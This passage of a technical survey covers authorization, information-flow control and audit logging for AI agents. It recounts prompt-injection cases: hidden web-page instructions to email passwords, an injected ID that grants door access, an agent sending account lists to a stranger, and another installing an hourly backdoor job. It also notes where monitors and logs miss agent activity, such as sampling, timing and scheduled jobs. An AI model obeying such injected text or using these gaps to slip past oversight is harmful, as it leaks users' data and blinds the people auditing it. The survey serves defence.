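South and colleagues extend OpenID Connect with two tokens for agents. An agent ID token describes the agent and can include its capabilities and limitations. A delegation token contains the scope and expiry of the delegation and refers to the agent's token and Alice's ID token. Alice signs the delegation token herself, so a service can check that she, and not just the company that runs the agent, granted the authority. Her signing key needs strong protection, because any program that can use it can delegate in her name.

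South and colleagues recommend basing an agent's permissions on limits to particular resources, such as folders or accounts, because ordinary software can enforce these limits exactly. A language model can translate a user's request into such limits, and the user can check the result. South and colleagues leave testing the accuracy of this translation to future work, and the studies of derived permissions described earlier suggest that the translation is the weakest part of the design.

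South concludes that existing OAuth standards work well when agents use several tools within one organisation and the user is present, but fall short when agents cross between organisations or work for hours without the user. Some newer protocols address parts of this problem. Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) sends an approval request to the user's phone while the agent waits. If the invoice came to $240, the bank could ask Alice this way. Google's Agent Payments Protocol records her instruction as a signed "intent mandate" and the particular purchase as a "cart mandate". The agent can create the cart mandate itself only if the purchase exactly meets the conditions in the intent mandate.

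Several dozen proposals are also before the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards such as OAuth. Anyone can submit a proposal as an Internet-Draft, which expires after six months unless the author replaces it. In June 2026, the IETF's OAuth working group received a new charter that explicitly covers agents acting for users. WIMSE, a group that works on identities for programs, held a meeting on agents that month.

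Sweeney goes furthest in keeping credentials away from the agent. A delegation server stores Alice's bank credential and makes the request to the bank, so the agent receives only the reply. The agent's own token lasts 15 minutes by default. If Alice revokes it, the server has to cancel it within one second and every token derived from it within five. An attacker who takes over the agent can't copy the bank credential but can still request anything the agent's token permits. The server is also an attractive target because it stores many people's credentials.

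The table gives the status of the main drafts. For all except Sweeney's and Hassan's own, the status is from Sweeney's July 2026 comparison, so some of these drafts may have lapsed since.

| Draft | What it provides | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Sweeney | A delegation server that keeps credentials from agents | Individual draft, version 00; expires January 29, 2027 |
| Hassan | Narrowing rules checked at every link | Individual draft, version 01; expires March 6, 2027 |
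| OAuth Identity Chaining | Carries identity between organisations but doesn't narrow scope | Working group document, approved for publication |
| WIMSE Architecture | Common terms and a model of trust between systems | Working group document |
| Workload Proof Token | Proof of possession for programs | Working group document |
| AI Agent Authentication and Authorization | A general framework | Individual draft, version 02; WIMSE discussing adoption |
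| Attenuating Authorization Tokens | Offline narrowing, as in macaroons | Individual draft, version 01 |
| Delegated Refresh Tokens | Lets agents continue while the user is offline | Individual draft, version 04 |
| Cross-Organizational Delegation | A list of requirements | Individual draft, version 00 |
| Credential Broker for Agents | Short-lived substitutes for real credentials | Individual draft, version 00 |
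| Delegate SD-JWT | Passes signed credentials from one holder to another | Individual draft, version 00 |
| OAuth for AI Agents on Behalf of Users | Names the agent when the user consents | Expired February 2026 |
| Agentic JWT | Ties a token to a checksum of the agent | Expired July 2026 |

Identity chaining, the only one of these with approval, preserves Alice's name across organisations but doesn't stop an agent from passing on too much authority. Developers who want to force agents to pass on narrower authority across companies therefore have to build on drafts that may change or disappear.

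### NIST's project on agent identity

NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, is working on practical guidance for companies. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed a project to show how existing standards could identify agents, link them to users and control what they may do. They asked how to handle actions "on behalf of" someone and how to tie an agent's actions to a person's approval. The project will first cover agents inside companies, not external agents from untrusted sources, so it would not initially help a bank that receives requests from strangers' agents. In *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, Galluzzo (2026) reports more than 600 responses.

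In August, NIST warned against running local agents under their users' accounts. In September, it published final guidelines on protecting access tokens (NIST, 2026). *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed in October with ten design principles. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, under these principles each agent has a separate identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and gets only minimal, temporary access. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten, and plans demonstrations and a practice guide.

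### Whether to limit re-delegation

Some designers want to stop agents from passing authority on, or to limit how many times it can be passed on. Sweeney recommends at most five hops because longer chains are harder to audit and revoke. If every agent delegates to three others, five hops produce 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 363 tokens, and ten hops produce 88,572. Hassan lets each service set its own maximum, which also stops an attacker from making the service process an enormous chain.

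In *Blocking Delegation is an Anti-pattern*, Karp argues that limits on delegation depth often make systems less secure. Suppose a program at the maximum depth can read and change a database, and wants a less trusted program to search it. The first program can't pass on read access alone, because that would add another hop, so it may share its own credential, which also permits changes. The log then attributes both programs' actions to one credential. Even if the system prevents sharing, the first program can forward the other's requests as its own.

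Setting limits on delegation also requires outsiders to know how a business works. In another of Karp's examples, a maximum of three hops suits every current use but fails when a company adds a security check that needs a fourth. Karp would replace a ban on delegation with a request not to delegate, ask anyone who delegates anyway for a reason, and log the exception.

Karp's evidence is years of consulting experience, not measurements, but the incentive is real. NIST reports that people already commonly share their own credentials with agents because it is convenient. However, Karp's alternative depends on most people following a reasonable policy, and an agent under an attacker's influence won't follow it. Any reason such an agent writes for breaking the policy is also worth little.

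A depth limit is also a poor way to contain damage. If each agent delegates to ten others, a five-hop limit still allows 111,110 tokens. For Alice's invoice, a shared $200 limit and a fixed payee protect her whether two or six agents handle the payment. Systems should let agents pass on narrower authority freely, enforce limits on totals and on the number of active tokens, and set the maximum depth high enough that ordinary work never reaches it. A complete ban on delegation makes sense for a few rights that nobody needs to share, such as the right to change the payee.

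### When the remote token omits part of the local record

Many services support only basic OAuth scopes. Suppose Alice's bank issues a token with her name, the scope `payments` and an expiry of 10:00. The payment agent's local record is much more specific than this token.

| Part | Local record | Bank's token | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Payment agent, run 62 | Missing | The bank's log shows only Alice |
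| Scope | $200 to Northwind, once | `payments` | The bank would accept $5,000 to anyone |
| Expiry | 9:30 | 10:00 | The token works for 30 minutes too long |
| Approval | Alice approved this payment | She agreed to general access in March | The bank can't tell whether she approved this payment |
| Trigger | Request from the email agent | Missing | The bank can't trace a bad payment to the invoice |

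The kernel can't correct this because it can't read the encrypted payment request. But the broker can keep the bank's token and make the payment itself, as Sweeney's delegation server does. It would compare each request with the local record and refuse one for $5,000. The kernel would block the agent's direct connections to the bank. This protects the scope and expiry, but somebody has to program the broker to handle each service's requests.

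The bank's log would still show only Alice's name. The broker could put the delegation record's number in the payment's reference field, if the bank provides one, so that an investigator can match the two logs. The broker also has to revoke the bank's token when Alice ends the local delegation.

If the payment agent runs on another company's computers, Alice's kernel can't restrict it, and only the limits in the token protect her. The token may also reveal little about the agent. Sweeney notes that the token's model field contains whatever the agent's operator enters, and that the token stays valid if the operator switches models. The broker should therefore check that the token is no broader than the local record before sending it to such an agent. If the bank can't issue a token that narrow, the broker should keep the token and make the payment from Alice's computer.

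## Controlling where data goes after an agent has read it

Alice's agent may need to read a customer list to answer a question and use the internet to look something up. With both permissions, it can send the list to anyone its network rules let it reach. A file rule controls whether the agent can open the list, and a network rule controls which connections it can make, but not what it sends over them. Neither rule can let the agent read the list and use the internet while stopping it from sending the list, because that requires tracking whether the data being sent came from the list. Allowing only certain websites gives limited protection, because an agent that can post to the site hosting Alice's project can usually post to an attacker's project there too.

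*Making Information Flow Explicit in HiStar* describes the same problem with a virus scanner, which has to read every file, and its update program, which has to use the internet. Cutting off the scanner's network access on Linux doesn't solve it, because an attacker who controls both programs could make the scanner copy private data into a temporary folder for the update program to send. The scanner could also trick a mail server into sending the data, or leak it bit by bit by locking parts of a shared file.

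### The label rule

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and applies three rules:

1. Each file, message or web page has a label.
2. A process that reads an item acquires its label, and passes it on to whatever it writes.
3. The system allows output only to destinations cleared for all the labels the process has acquired.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) explain in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* that a confidentiality label can be a set of permitted readers. A process that has read several items may send data only to people who are permitted to read all of them. If the items have reader sets S₁, S₂, …, the process has the label S = S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ … and may send data to a group R only if R ⊆ S.

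The table follows an agent that reads a public web page, an email from Bob to Alice, and Alice's password file.

| After reading | Permitted readers of its output | May post publicly? | May email Bob? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everyone | yes | yes |
| The web page | Everyone | yes | yes |
| Bob's email | Alice and Bob | no | yes |
| The password file | Alice | no | no |

If the web page contains a hidden instruction to email Alice's passwords to a stranger, the model may try to follow it, but the system blocks the email because the stranger isn't in the set {Alice}. The agent can answer Bob before it opens the password file but not afterwards, even if the answer has nothing to do with passwords.

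Integrity labels track who could have influenced the data. In the simplest version, data is either trusted or untrusted, and anything derived from untrusted data is untrusted too. A system can then require that important actions, such as payments, depend only on trusted data. Under that rule, the agent in the table could no longer make payments once it had read the web page.

### Asbestos, HiStar and Flume

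Three research operating systems enforced such labels in the 2000s. They let any program create a label for its own data and choose who could remove it. Older label systems, mostly designed for military use, let only administrators create labels or release labelled data.

In **Asbestos**, each process had a send label, which recorded what it had already been exposed to, and a receive label, which set the most it could accept (Efstathopoulos, Krohn and colleagues, *Labels and Event Processes in the Asbestos Operating System*). The kernel delivered a message only if the sender's send label fell within the recipient's receive label. It then added the sender's send label to the recipient's send label.

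Asbestos's main application was a web server. A process that handled several users' data would soon have been unable to reply to any of them, so Asbestos divided the process into small isolated parts, one for each user. Each stored session used about 6 kilobytes of memory. With 10,000 sessions, the server handled about half as many connections a second as Apache did when it started a new process for each request.

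The automatic label changes could leak data. Suppose process A has a secret and tries to send one bit of it to process C. Two helpers, B₀ and B₁, regularly send messages to C. A sends a message to one helper, which acquires A's label and can no longer send messages to C. C can determine the bit from which helper's messages have stopped. Krohn and Tromer argue that Asbestos's design inherently allows high-capacity leaks of this kind, and prove that Flume's does not. HiStar and Flume instead require a process to request a label change before it can receive the data.

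HiStar labelled every object in its kernel, including files, threads and network devices. It had no root account and used labels to build all other protection, including user accounts. A virus scanner had to take on the label of a user's private files before it could read them, and could then send nothing to the network or the update program. A 110-line program called `wrap` had the right to remove the label, so it could show the user the scanner's results. The user had to trust `wrap` and a kernel of about 20,000 lines, but not the scanner, which had more than 40,000 lines.

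Scanning a large file took as long on HiStar as on Linux, but starting a program in the usual Unix way took about seven times as long. HiStar also dropped some Unix features, such as the set-user-ID bit and the record of when someone last read a file.

*Information Flow Control for Standard OS Abstractions* (Krohn, Yip and colleagues, 2007) describes **Flume**, which added labels to Linux through a monitor outside the kernel. Each label has separate rights for adding and removing it. If Bob lets every program add his label but keeps the right to remove it, any program can read his files, but only those he trusts can send the contents out. The paper calls this policy export protection, and it matches the rule "read this but don't send it" exactly.

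Krohn and colleagues adapted a wiki with 91,000 lines of code by changing about 1,000 lines and adding a security module of similar size. The new version was 43 percent slower at reading pages and 34 percent slower at writing them. Unlike HiStar, Flume also depended on the whole Linux kernel being secure.

Mainstream systems didn't adopt these designs, largely because developers would have had to redesign or adapt their programs. *Making Information Flow Explicit in HiStar* says that adding labels to Linux is also error-prone, partly because some system calls have poorly defined behaviour. According to *Laminar*, operating systems are also inefficient at tracking data inside a program. An agent's harness normally keeps everything the model has read in one process, so a kernel that labelled only processes would give a harmless calendar entry the same label as the password file.

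### CaMeL and FIDES

Some agent systems track labels in the harness and keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses actions. CaMeL and FIDES, both from 2025, build on Simon Willison's Dual LLM pattern. In that pattern, a planning model uses tools without reading untrusted data, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools.

CaMeL's planning model decides the sequence of tool calls from the user's request alone, so text in a message can't add a step, but it can change the values a step uses. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, tested this in a simulated smart home. The owner asked the agent to give their daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. An attacker had added text with a different ID to the message, and the agent gave access to the person with that ID. A data-flow policy could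 have required the ID to come from a trusted source, but CaMeL makes no such checks unless somebody supplies policies, as *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) points out.

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues developed at Microsoft, hides data only when reading it would make the planning model's label more restrictive. If Alice asks it to summarise three emails and send the summary to Bob, it works like this:

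1. The planning model calls the mail tool. FIDES stores the untrusted text in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name.
2. The planning model asks the quarantined model to summarise the variable. FIDES stores the summary in a second variable with the same label.
3. The planning model requests a message to Bob containing the second variable. Ordinary code checks the labels, inserts the text and sends the message.

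An instruction hidden in the emails can distort the summary but can't change the recipient. If Bob isn't allowed to read the emails, the code blocks the message. In FIDES, ordinary code runs the check before each tool call, so *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) misdescribes the design when it criticises FIDES for leaving enforcement to the model.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's 97 tasks, which cover office work, travel, banking and the chat service Slack. They combined each task with the attacks for its setting, 36 in all, and labelled as untrusted every data field that any attack used. The table shows results with GPT-4o. The last four columns give the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

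| System | Successful attacks | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 0 | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES without label checks | 21 | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES with label checks | 0 | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The attack counts exclude cases that Costa and colleagues thought the benchmark had scored wrongly. The label checks stopped every remaining attack, but the ordinary agent completed far fewer tasks with them. Hiding data in variables recovered some of the lost tasks, except for those involving travel.

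The policy itself causes some of the losses. Several banking tasks, for example, ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and prompt injection attacks rely on the same behavior. Other losses happened because GPT-4o confused variable names or made unnecessary calls. OpenAI's o1 raised the completion rate for travel tasks from 41 to 68 percent. Both models are now old, so current ones would probably lose fewer tasks.

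FIDES controls the data an agent sends but not what its choice of actions reveals. Suppose an agent learns whether a patient has a certain illness and then visits one of two public websites depending on the answer. Neither request contains the diagnosis, but anyone who can see which site the agent visited can infer the diagnosis. Costa and colleagues accept this limitation because preventing such leaks would rule out too many ordinary actions. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) warns that an attacker can make such leaks efficient.

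### SEAgent

Ji and colleagues' system, SEAgent, labels tools, databases and other agents, and records how information moves between them in a graph. One of its rules blocks any path from a tool that returns highly sensitive personal data to the email tool, however many agents or tools lie between them. Another rule blocks paths from untrusted outside data to tools that make important changes.

On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39.14 percent of the time against an unprotected agent and never against SEAgent. A second benchmark, InjecAgent, includes attacks that instruct the agent to collect private data and email it out. These succeeded 43 to 46 percent of the time without protection, depending on the kind of data, and SEAgent stopped all of them.

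Ji and colleagues measured usefulness on a different benchmark, API-Bank, which has 214 tasks. SEAgent made slightly more correct tool calls than the unprotected agent on tasks that needed one tool or at least three, but fewer on those that needed two (71 against 79 percent). It wrongly blocked only two tasks, both because the agent had read Wikipedia, which carried an "unfiltered" label. Ji and colleagues didn't measure how many of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks SEAgent could complete, so these results don't show that it avoids the losses FIDES had.

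SEAgent also allows any action that no rule covers. The rule against emailing personal data applies only to the email tool, so an administrator who adds a file-upload tool has to write another rule. A system that checks the permitted readers of every destination would be safer, but someone would have to label much more data.

### Who may release labelled data

Under strict label rules, an agent becomes less useful the more it reads. If one email is for Alice and Bob and another is for Alice and Carol, a summary of both can go only to Alice. Declassification is a deliberate exception that lets labelled data go to someone the rules would exclude. Endorsement is the corresponding exception for integrity, and lets a system treat certain untrusted data as trusted, such as a manual that Alice wants the agent to follow.

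The agent's model shouldn't authorise either exception, because an attacker may control its output. In Flume, only a process with the right to remove a label could declassify the data, and data with several labels needed separate consent for each. Similarly, Alice could release her own notes, but a document that combined them with her employer's customer list would need the employer's consent too.

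The one-time exceptions in Zhang's Agent libOS leave the labels on the original data unchanged, so sending the same data again requires another approval. Approving the release of secret data also doesn't make untrusted data trusted. Costa and colleagues describe a further safeguard that allows exceptions to the confidentiality rule only if untrusted data didn't influence the decision to send, so an instruction hidden in that data can't trigger the release.

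Even an authorised person may not know what they are releasing. HiStar's `wrap` could safely show the scanner's report to Alice, but publishing even a yes-or-no answer about whether her files contained a virus would have been risky, because a compromised scanner could have used it to reveal one bit of anything it had read. A model's summary can hold far more hidden data, for instance in the first letters of its sentences.

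FIDES can reduce this risk by restricting the quarantined model to a yes-or-no answer or a choice from a short list. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, and a choice from eight options carries at most three. But 128 yes-or-no answers can reveal a 128-bit encryption key, so a system should limit the total number of bits for a task as well as the size of each answer.

### Labels inside a model's context

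If an agent's model runs on another company's servers, the harness sends that company everything the agent reads. A kernel that strictly enforced labels would therefore cut the agent off from its model as soon as the agent opened the password file, unless Alice had cleared the company to receive her passwords. Costa and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that attackers can't observe what the agent sends to the model.

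Any part of the context may affect the reply, and nobody can reliably tell which parts did. FIDES therefore gives each reply the combined label of everything in the context that produced it. Costa and colleagues also describe a less restrictive method by Siddiqui and colleagues. It identifies the messages that influenced a reply and generates the reply again from those messages alone, so the new reply needs only those messages' labels.

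A harness also has to preserve labels when it summarises the older parts of a long conversation. Without them, later checks can't recognise secret or untrusted data. But if the summary inherits every label, a single untrusted web page makes the whole summary untrusted, as Shah and Kathrotia (2026) point out in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. They suggest summarising trusted and untrusted parts separately, tracking the source of each claim, or replacing old tool results with placeholders instead of summarising them.

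Notes that an agent keeps between sessions need labels too. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test in which 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model kept a claim but lost its source's limits on its use. Storing a label with each note eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions.

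## What the action log records

When a sandbox blocks a write or a label check blocks an upload, Alice can examine the event afterwards only if a program recorded it. Programs at several levels of the computer can record such events, and each has access to different facts.

Suppose Alice asks for her diagram, and at 9:00 the agent proposes to run the project's script, `./build.sh`. Alice clicks "Yes". The script rewrites `README.md`, then tries to overwrite `notes.txt` and fails. The agent's account, `drafter`, may write anywhere in the project folder, but a Landlock sandbox lets the agent change only `README.md`.

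### One command in five records

**The transcript.** Claude Code writes each session to a text file with one record per line. *Reading a Claude Code session, line by line* explains that the record of a proposed command contains the model's text and its tool call. Shortened, the one for Alice's command might look like this:

```
{ "timestamp": "2026-12-05T09:00:00.104Z", "sessionId": "5f0c",
  "message": { "content": [
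    { "type": "text", "text": "I'll run the build script to add the diagram." },
    { "type": "tool_use", "id": "toolu_01", "name": "Bash",
      "input": { "command": "./build.sh" } } ] } }
```

A later record with the same tool-call ID holds the command's output and exit code. The transcript also contains Alice's request, and its `origin.kind` field gives the trigger, according to the *Claude Code Glossary* from Apache SkyWalking, an open-source monitoring project. But the transcript doesn't list the files that the script changed. Claude Code saves earlier versions of files only when the model changes them with its editing tools, so it saves none for changes made through the shell.

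**The tool log.** Claude Code can also send events to a server that an administrator chooses. Anthropic's *Monitoring* describes the event for a completed tool call, which here might contain:

```
event.name: tool_result         event.timestamp: 2026-12-05T09:00:07.610Z
user.email: alice@example.com   session.id: 5f0c    prompt.id: 8b21
tool_name: Bash                 tool_use_id: toolu_01
success: false                  decision_source: user_temporary
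tool_parameters: {"full_command": "./build.sh"}
```

This is the best record of the approval, since `user_temporary` means that Alice approved the call herself. If she had chosen "don't ask again" last month, the source would be `config`. That value also covers company policy, other settings and tools that need no approval, and the event doesn't show which applied. In Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, the source is also `config` when the reviewing model approves a call, and only a separate field, `classifier_verdict`, shows that the model was involved. The email address is Alice's because Claude Code has no account of its own. If she uses an API key instead of signing in, the address is missing unless an administrator adds it.

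**The Linux audit system.** The kernel can log the failed write to `notes.txt` as three linked records, adapted here from examples by Salaün:

```
type=LANDLOCK_ACCESS msg=audit(1796461207.512:33): domain=1c40be5d2
  blockers=fs.write_file path="/home/alice/project/notes.txt"
type=LANDLOCK_DOMAIN msg=audit(1796461207.512:33): domain=1c40be5d2
  status=allocated pid=289 uid=1007 exe="/usr/bin/agent-launcher"
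type=SYSCALL msg=audit(1796461207.512:33): syscall=257 success=no exit=-13
  ppid=301 pid=312 auid=1000 uid=1007 comm="build.sh"
```

All three records have the serial number 33 because they describe one event. System call 257 is `openat`, a newer form of `open`, and -13 means "permission denied". The user ID 1007 belongs to `drafter`, and `auid` is the login ID, which identifies Alice. The domain number identifies the sandbox. The kernel doesn't reuse this number while the computer is running, so it would identify an agent's run better than a process ID.

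Landlock's records cover only refused access. To log the successful write to `README.md`, an administrator has to set an audit rule, and the resulting entry has no domain number. Landlock also leaves out refusals for programs that start inside the sandbox, such as `build.sh`, unless the launcher turns on logging for them.

**eBPF tracing.** An eBPF program can run inside the kernel whenever a chosen event occurs, such as a system call, and record details of it. Developers choose the format, so there is no standard entry. One for the first write might be:

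```
09:00:07.498 pid=312 ppid=301 uid=1007 comm=build.sh
  openat("README.md", O_WRONLY|O_TRUNC) = 3
```

The 3 is a file descriptor, so the call succeeded. Some tools, including the one that *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes, record only successful operations and would omit the attempt to change `notes.txt`.

**Windows event tracing.** Event Tracing for Windows lets the kernel and other components publish events, such as a program starting or a file changing, for monitoring software to collect. Microsoft Defender, a security product, uses it among other sources. If the agent ran a similar script under Alice's account on Windows, Defender's table of file events might contain:

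```
Timestamp: 2026-12-05T09:00:07.498Z    ActionType: FileModified
FileName: README.md                    InitiatingProcessFileName: cmd.exe
InitiatingProcessCommandLine: cmd.exe /c build.cmd
InitiatingProcessParentFileName: claude.exe
InitiatingProcessAccountName: alice
```

The table compares what the five records contain.

| Record | Actor | Delegator | Scope | Approval | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
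| Transcript | Session and model | Not named | Permission mode only | Permission mode only | Alice's request |
| Tool log | Session | Alice's email address | None | Who or what approved | ID of her request |
| Linux audit | User ID and process ID | Login ID | The blocked access, if any | None | Parent process |
| eBPF | User ID and process ID | Login ID, if the tool collects it | None | None | Parent process |
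| Windows events | Program and account | The same account | None | None | Parent process |

### Joining reasons to effects

The kernel's records show what the script did to each file, but the model's stated reason for running the script appears only in the transcript, which doesn't list the file operations. The model wrote that reason itself, and it may be wrong or the product of a prompt injection.

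An investigator therefore needs both kinds of record, but they share no identifier. The tool-call ID links the transcript to the tool log, and the process ID links kernel records to one another. Investigators can match the two groups only by time, command and file name, which isn't enough when ten agents run the same script at once. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) had to reconstruct how and why about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes had coordinated the attack.

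Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, join the two levels without changing the agent's software:

1. eBPF probes on the functions that encrypt and decrypt network traffic copy the agent's messages to and from its model in readable form.
2. Other probes record the programs, file operations and network connections of the agent and all its child processes.
3. A program outside the kernel links the model's replies to these actions using three signals: whether the process descends from the agent, whether the action came within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a reply, and whether a command, file name or web address in the reply also appears in the system call.
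4. A second language model reads the combined record and looks for suspicious behaviour.

The timing signal would fail in Alice's case because she took seven seconds to click "Yes", but the command's text and the process tree would still connect the reply to the script.

AgentSight slowed three coding tasks, each run three times, by an average of 2.9 percent. In a security test, an agent had to build a project whose README led to a web page with hidden instructions. The agent followed them and sent Linux's list of user accounts to a stranger's server. AgentSight reduced 521 recorded events to 37, and the second model identified the attack. The demonstration is convincing, but Zheng and colleagues didn't measure how often the system links the wrong events or raises false alarms.

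It also misses a job that an agent schedules for an hour later, because the job runs outside the agent's process tree and long past the time limit. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) solves this by giving each new prompt a number that the kernel-level tool copies to child processes, to files they write and to network connections. A process that later opens or runs one of those files also receives the number. The numbers spread much as the labels in Asbestos did, but AgentLoupe records where they go without blocking anything.

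In one test, an agent installed an hourly job that gave an attacker remote control of the computer. AgentLoupe traced the resulting connection back to the model interaction that had created the job. In another test, an agent followed a harmful rule that had been added to a file of standing instructions in an earlier session. AgentLoupe linked the two sessions through that file.

AgentLoupe's added tracking slowed three tasks by 4.5 to 8.0 percent, compared with 1.7 to 4.5 percent for AgentSight on the same tasks. It could also link unrelated work, since a number can spread through a shared file. AgentLoupe limits this by giving each new prompt a new number with a reference to the old one. Bao and colleagues haven't measured how many links are wrong or missing.

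Agent-Warden tracks processes and files in a similar way but doesn't read prompts. It reconstructed the expected chain in all 120 runs of one scripted scenario and slowed a stress test by 0.2 to 3.5 percent. The labels it uses for tracking disappear when the computer restarts or when the kernel removes a file's i-node from memory, so it could lose track of a job that runs the next night. It also misses file changes made through memory mapping, which lets a program edit a file as if the file were part of the program's own memory.

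All three systems add links to software that wasn't designed to provide them. Zhang's Agent libOS itself records the links that connect a model call to the tool, the decision, any human approval and the effect, and it flags missing steps. These links are more reliable than inferred ones, but they cover only operations that go through its runtime.

### Inferring the agent in Microsoft Defender

Actions are hardest to attribute when an agent works through an ordinary program. Cowork can operate Word by controlling the screen, and Windows then records that `winword.exe` changed the document under Alice's account. The consulting firm Security Risk Advisors points out in *The AI Attribution Problem Nobody in Security Is Talking About* (2026) that Defender has no field marking an action as an AI's. The firm's model therefore scores each event from 0 to 100 by how strongly the surrounding evidence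 suggests that the agent caused it.

| Category | Score | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Direct AI, local | 90–100 | The agent's own program acted |
| Direct AI, network | 80–100 | The agent contacted an AI company or Microsoft 365 |
| AI-mediated | 50–79 | Another program acted on a file the agent had used, in the same session and soon afterwards |
| Weak | 30–49 | There is some evidence, but too little to attribute the action |
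| Background | Below 30 | Probably an update or system service |

The full scoring rules appear in the firm's *The AI Attribution Problem, Now With Queries* (2026). If Cowork reads a report and changes it in Word three minutes later, the change earns 25 points because the agent used the same file within the past 30 minutes, 15 because Word runs in the same user session, and 20 because the agent was active within the past five minutes. With a total of 60 points, the change is classified as "AI-mediated".

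If Alice edits the report herself three minutes after Cowork reads it, her change also scores 60. If Cowork waits 20 minutes after reading the report before editing it, the points for timing fall from 20 to 5, and the agent's edit scores 45, which is only "weak". The score measures how close an event is to the agent's activity, and people often work on the same files as their agents.

The model also subtracts 50 points from anything in the session that Windows reserves for services, to filter out routine background activity, but this could hide a service that an agent installed. Several agents working at once can make the timing harder to interpret, and activity inside Cowork's virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system) needs separate monitoring. The lists of program names and commands also need regular updates.

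Security Risk Advisors recommend automatic alerts only for the two "direct" categories. They publish no error rates, so the model is useful for finding events to investigate but can't establish whether Alice or her agent deleted a file. Microsoft has since announced a preview that identifies more than 20 kinds of local agent and lets investigators compare their activity with other events (Shteinberg, 2026, *The next frontier in endpoint security*). Even when investigators know which agents are present, an edit in Word could have come from either the agent or the user.

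### The fields a usable record needs

A record written when the action happens can avoid much of this guesswork. Shah and Kathrotia propose that the harness write one whenever information moves between the agent's context, history, memory and surroundings. This includes tool calls, but also reading a web page, shortening a conversation, saving a note, undoing work and delegating to a sub-agent. Each record has six groups of fields:

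1. The kind of event, its step and session, the time, and a hash of the previous record that makes tampering detectable.
2. Who or what acted, the person responsible, the permission used, and the approval's ID and number of uses.
3. The inputs, identified by hashes, with labels for their trustworthiness and confidentiality.
4. The outputs, identified and labelled in the same way.
5. The checks that ran, their results, and any rules the agent still had to follow.
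6. For actions and undone work, the saved versions of files, conversation and memory, and the model server's matching session.

Without a count of how many times an approval has been used, an agent that retries a payment after a crash could use the same approval twice. The next table shows which fields each control depends on.

| Control | Fields it needs |
|---|---|
| Least privilege | Tool, arguments, permission and approval |
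| Approvals that survive a restart | Approval ID, number of uses and the user's constraints |
| Information-flow control | Labels and the links between inputs and outputs |
| Monitoring for broken rules | Time, approval and rules still in force |
| Accountability | Linked records and the responsible person |
| Finding the cause of a failure | Links between steps, and intermediate files |
| Recovery | IDs of the saved versions and the server session |

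Missing log fields can make a monitor almost unusable. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of existing agent logs that rarely included approvals and never included times. The study's general rules caught most attacks but also flagged 29.3 percent of harmless runs.

They tested their own format on 240 scripted runs, half of them with deliberate faults such as a reused approval or a forgotten user constraint. A log of tool calls alone revealed 16.7 percent of the faulty runs. A standard set of monitoring events revealed 23.3 percent but also flagged 35 percent of the harmless runs. The full records revealed 98.3 percent with no false alarms and identified the step that caused the fault in the same percentage of faulty runs.

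Removing fields showed which ones mattered most for finding that step. The success rate fell to 48.3 percent without the links between inputs and outputs, to 65.0 percent without the approval and server-session fields, and to 83.3 percent without the record of what changed when the harness shortened or rewrote text. Shah and Kathrotia chose faults that their fields could expose, so the overall rate may not hold for real failures, but the drops are still good evidence that a list of tool calls is not enough.

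Their format lacks two things that Alice's case requires: a separate field for the trigger, and a process ID or sandbox number to link its entries to the kernel's records. If the harness and the kernel both logged a reference to the delegation record, each entry could be linked to its trigger and to the kernel's records. The entry for `notes.txt` would then lead directly to the command Alice approved.

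### Volume and sampling

Shah and Kathrotia's records average 524 bytes because they contain hashes and references instead of full text. A run with a thousand records produces about half a megabyte, and a million such runs a day would produce half a terabyte. Writing a record typically takes 12 to 82 microseconds, depending on its kind, so storage is a bigger problem than speed. A thousand screenshots can take up hundreds of megabytes or more, and an investigator can't recreate a screen that has since changed.

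Kernel records accumulate quickly too, since building one program can open thousands of files. AgentSight therefore discards events from unrelated processes before they leave the kernel. Without such filters, the Linux audit system may silently drop records when its queue is full. Landlock reports the total number of refusals when a sandbox closes, so an investigator can compare that total with the entries in the log. However, some refusals may be missing from the log because of a filter, and Landlock doesn't count certain routine permission probes.

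Performance monitoring often keeps only a random sample of records, which works badly for evidence. Suppose a system keeps one record in 100, and five records connect a malicious web page to a stolen file. If the system chooses each record independently, the chance of keeping all five is one in ten billion. Sampling whole runs at the same rate keeps the five records together, but still loses 99 percent of attacks. It is better to keep every approval, refusal, change and outgoing connection, and to combine repeated reads of the same file into one entry with a count.

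### The privacy of people in the logs

An agent's log is also a record of its user's work. According to Apache SkyWalking's *Claude Code Adapter*, transcripts contain the full text of the user's prompts and of the tools' inputs and results. They may therefore include another person's email or a customer's medical history, even though neither person chose to use an agent. AgentSight's probes copy the same material from the traffic between the agent and its model.

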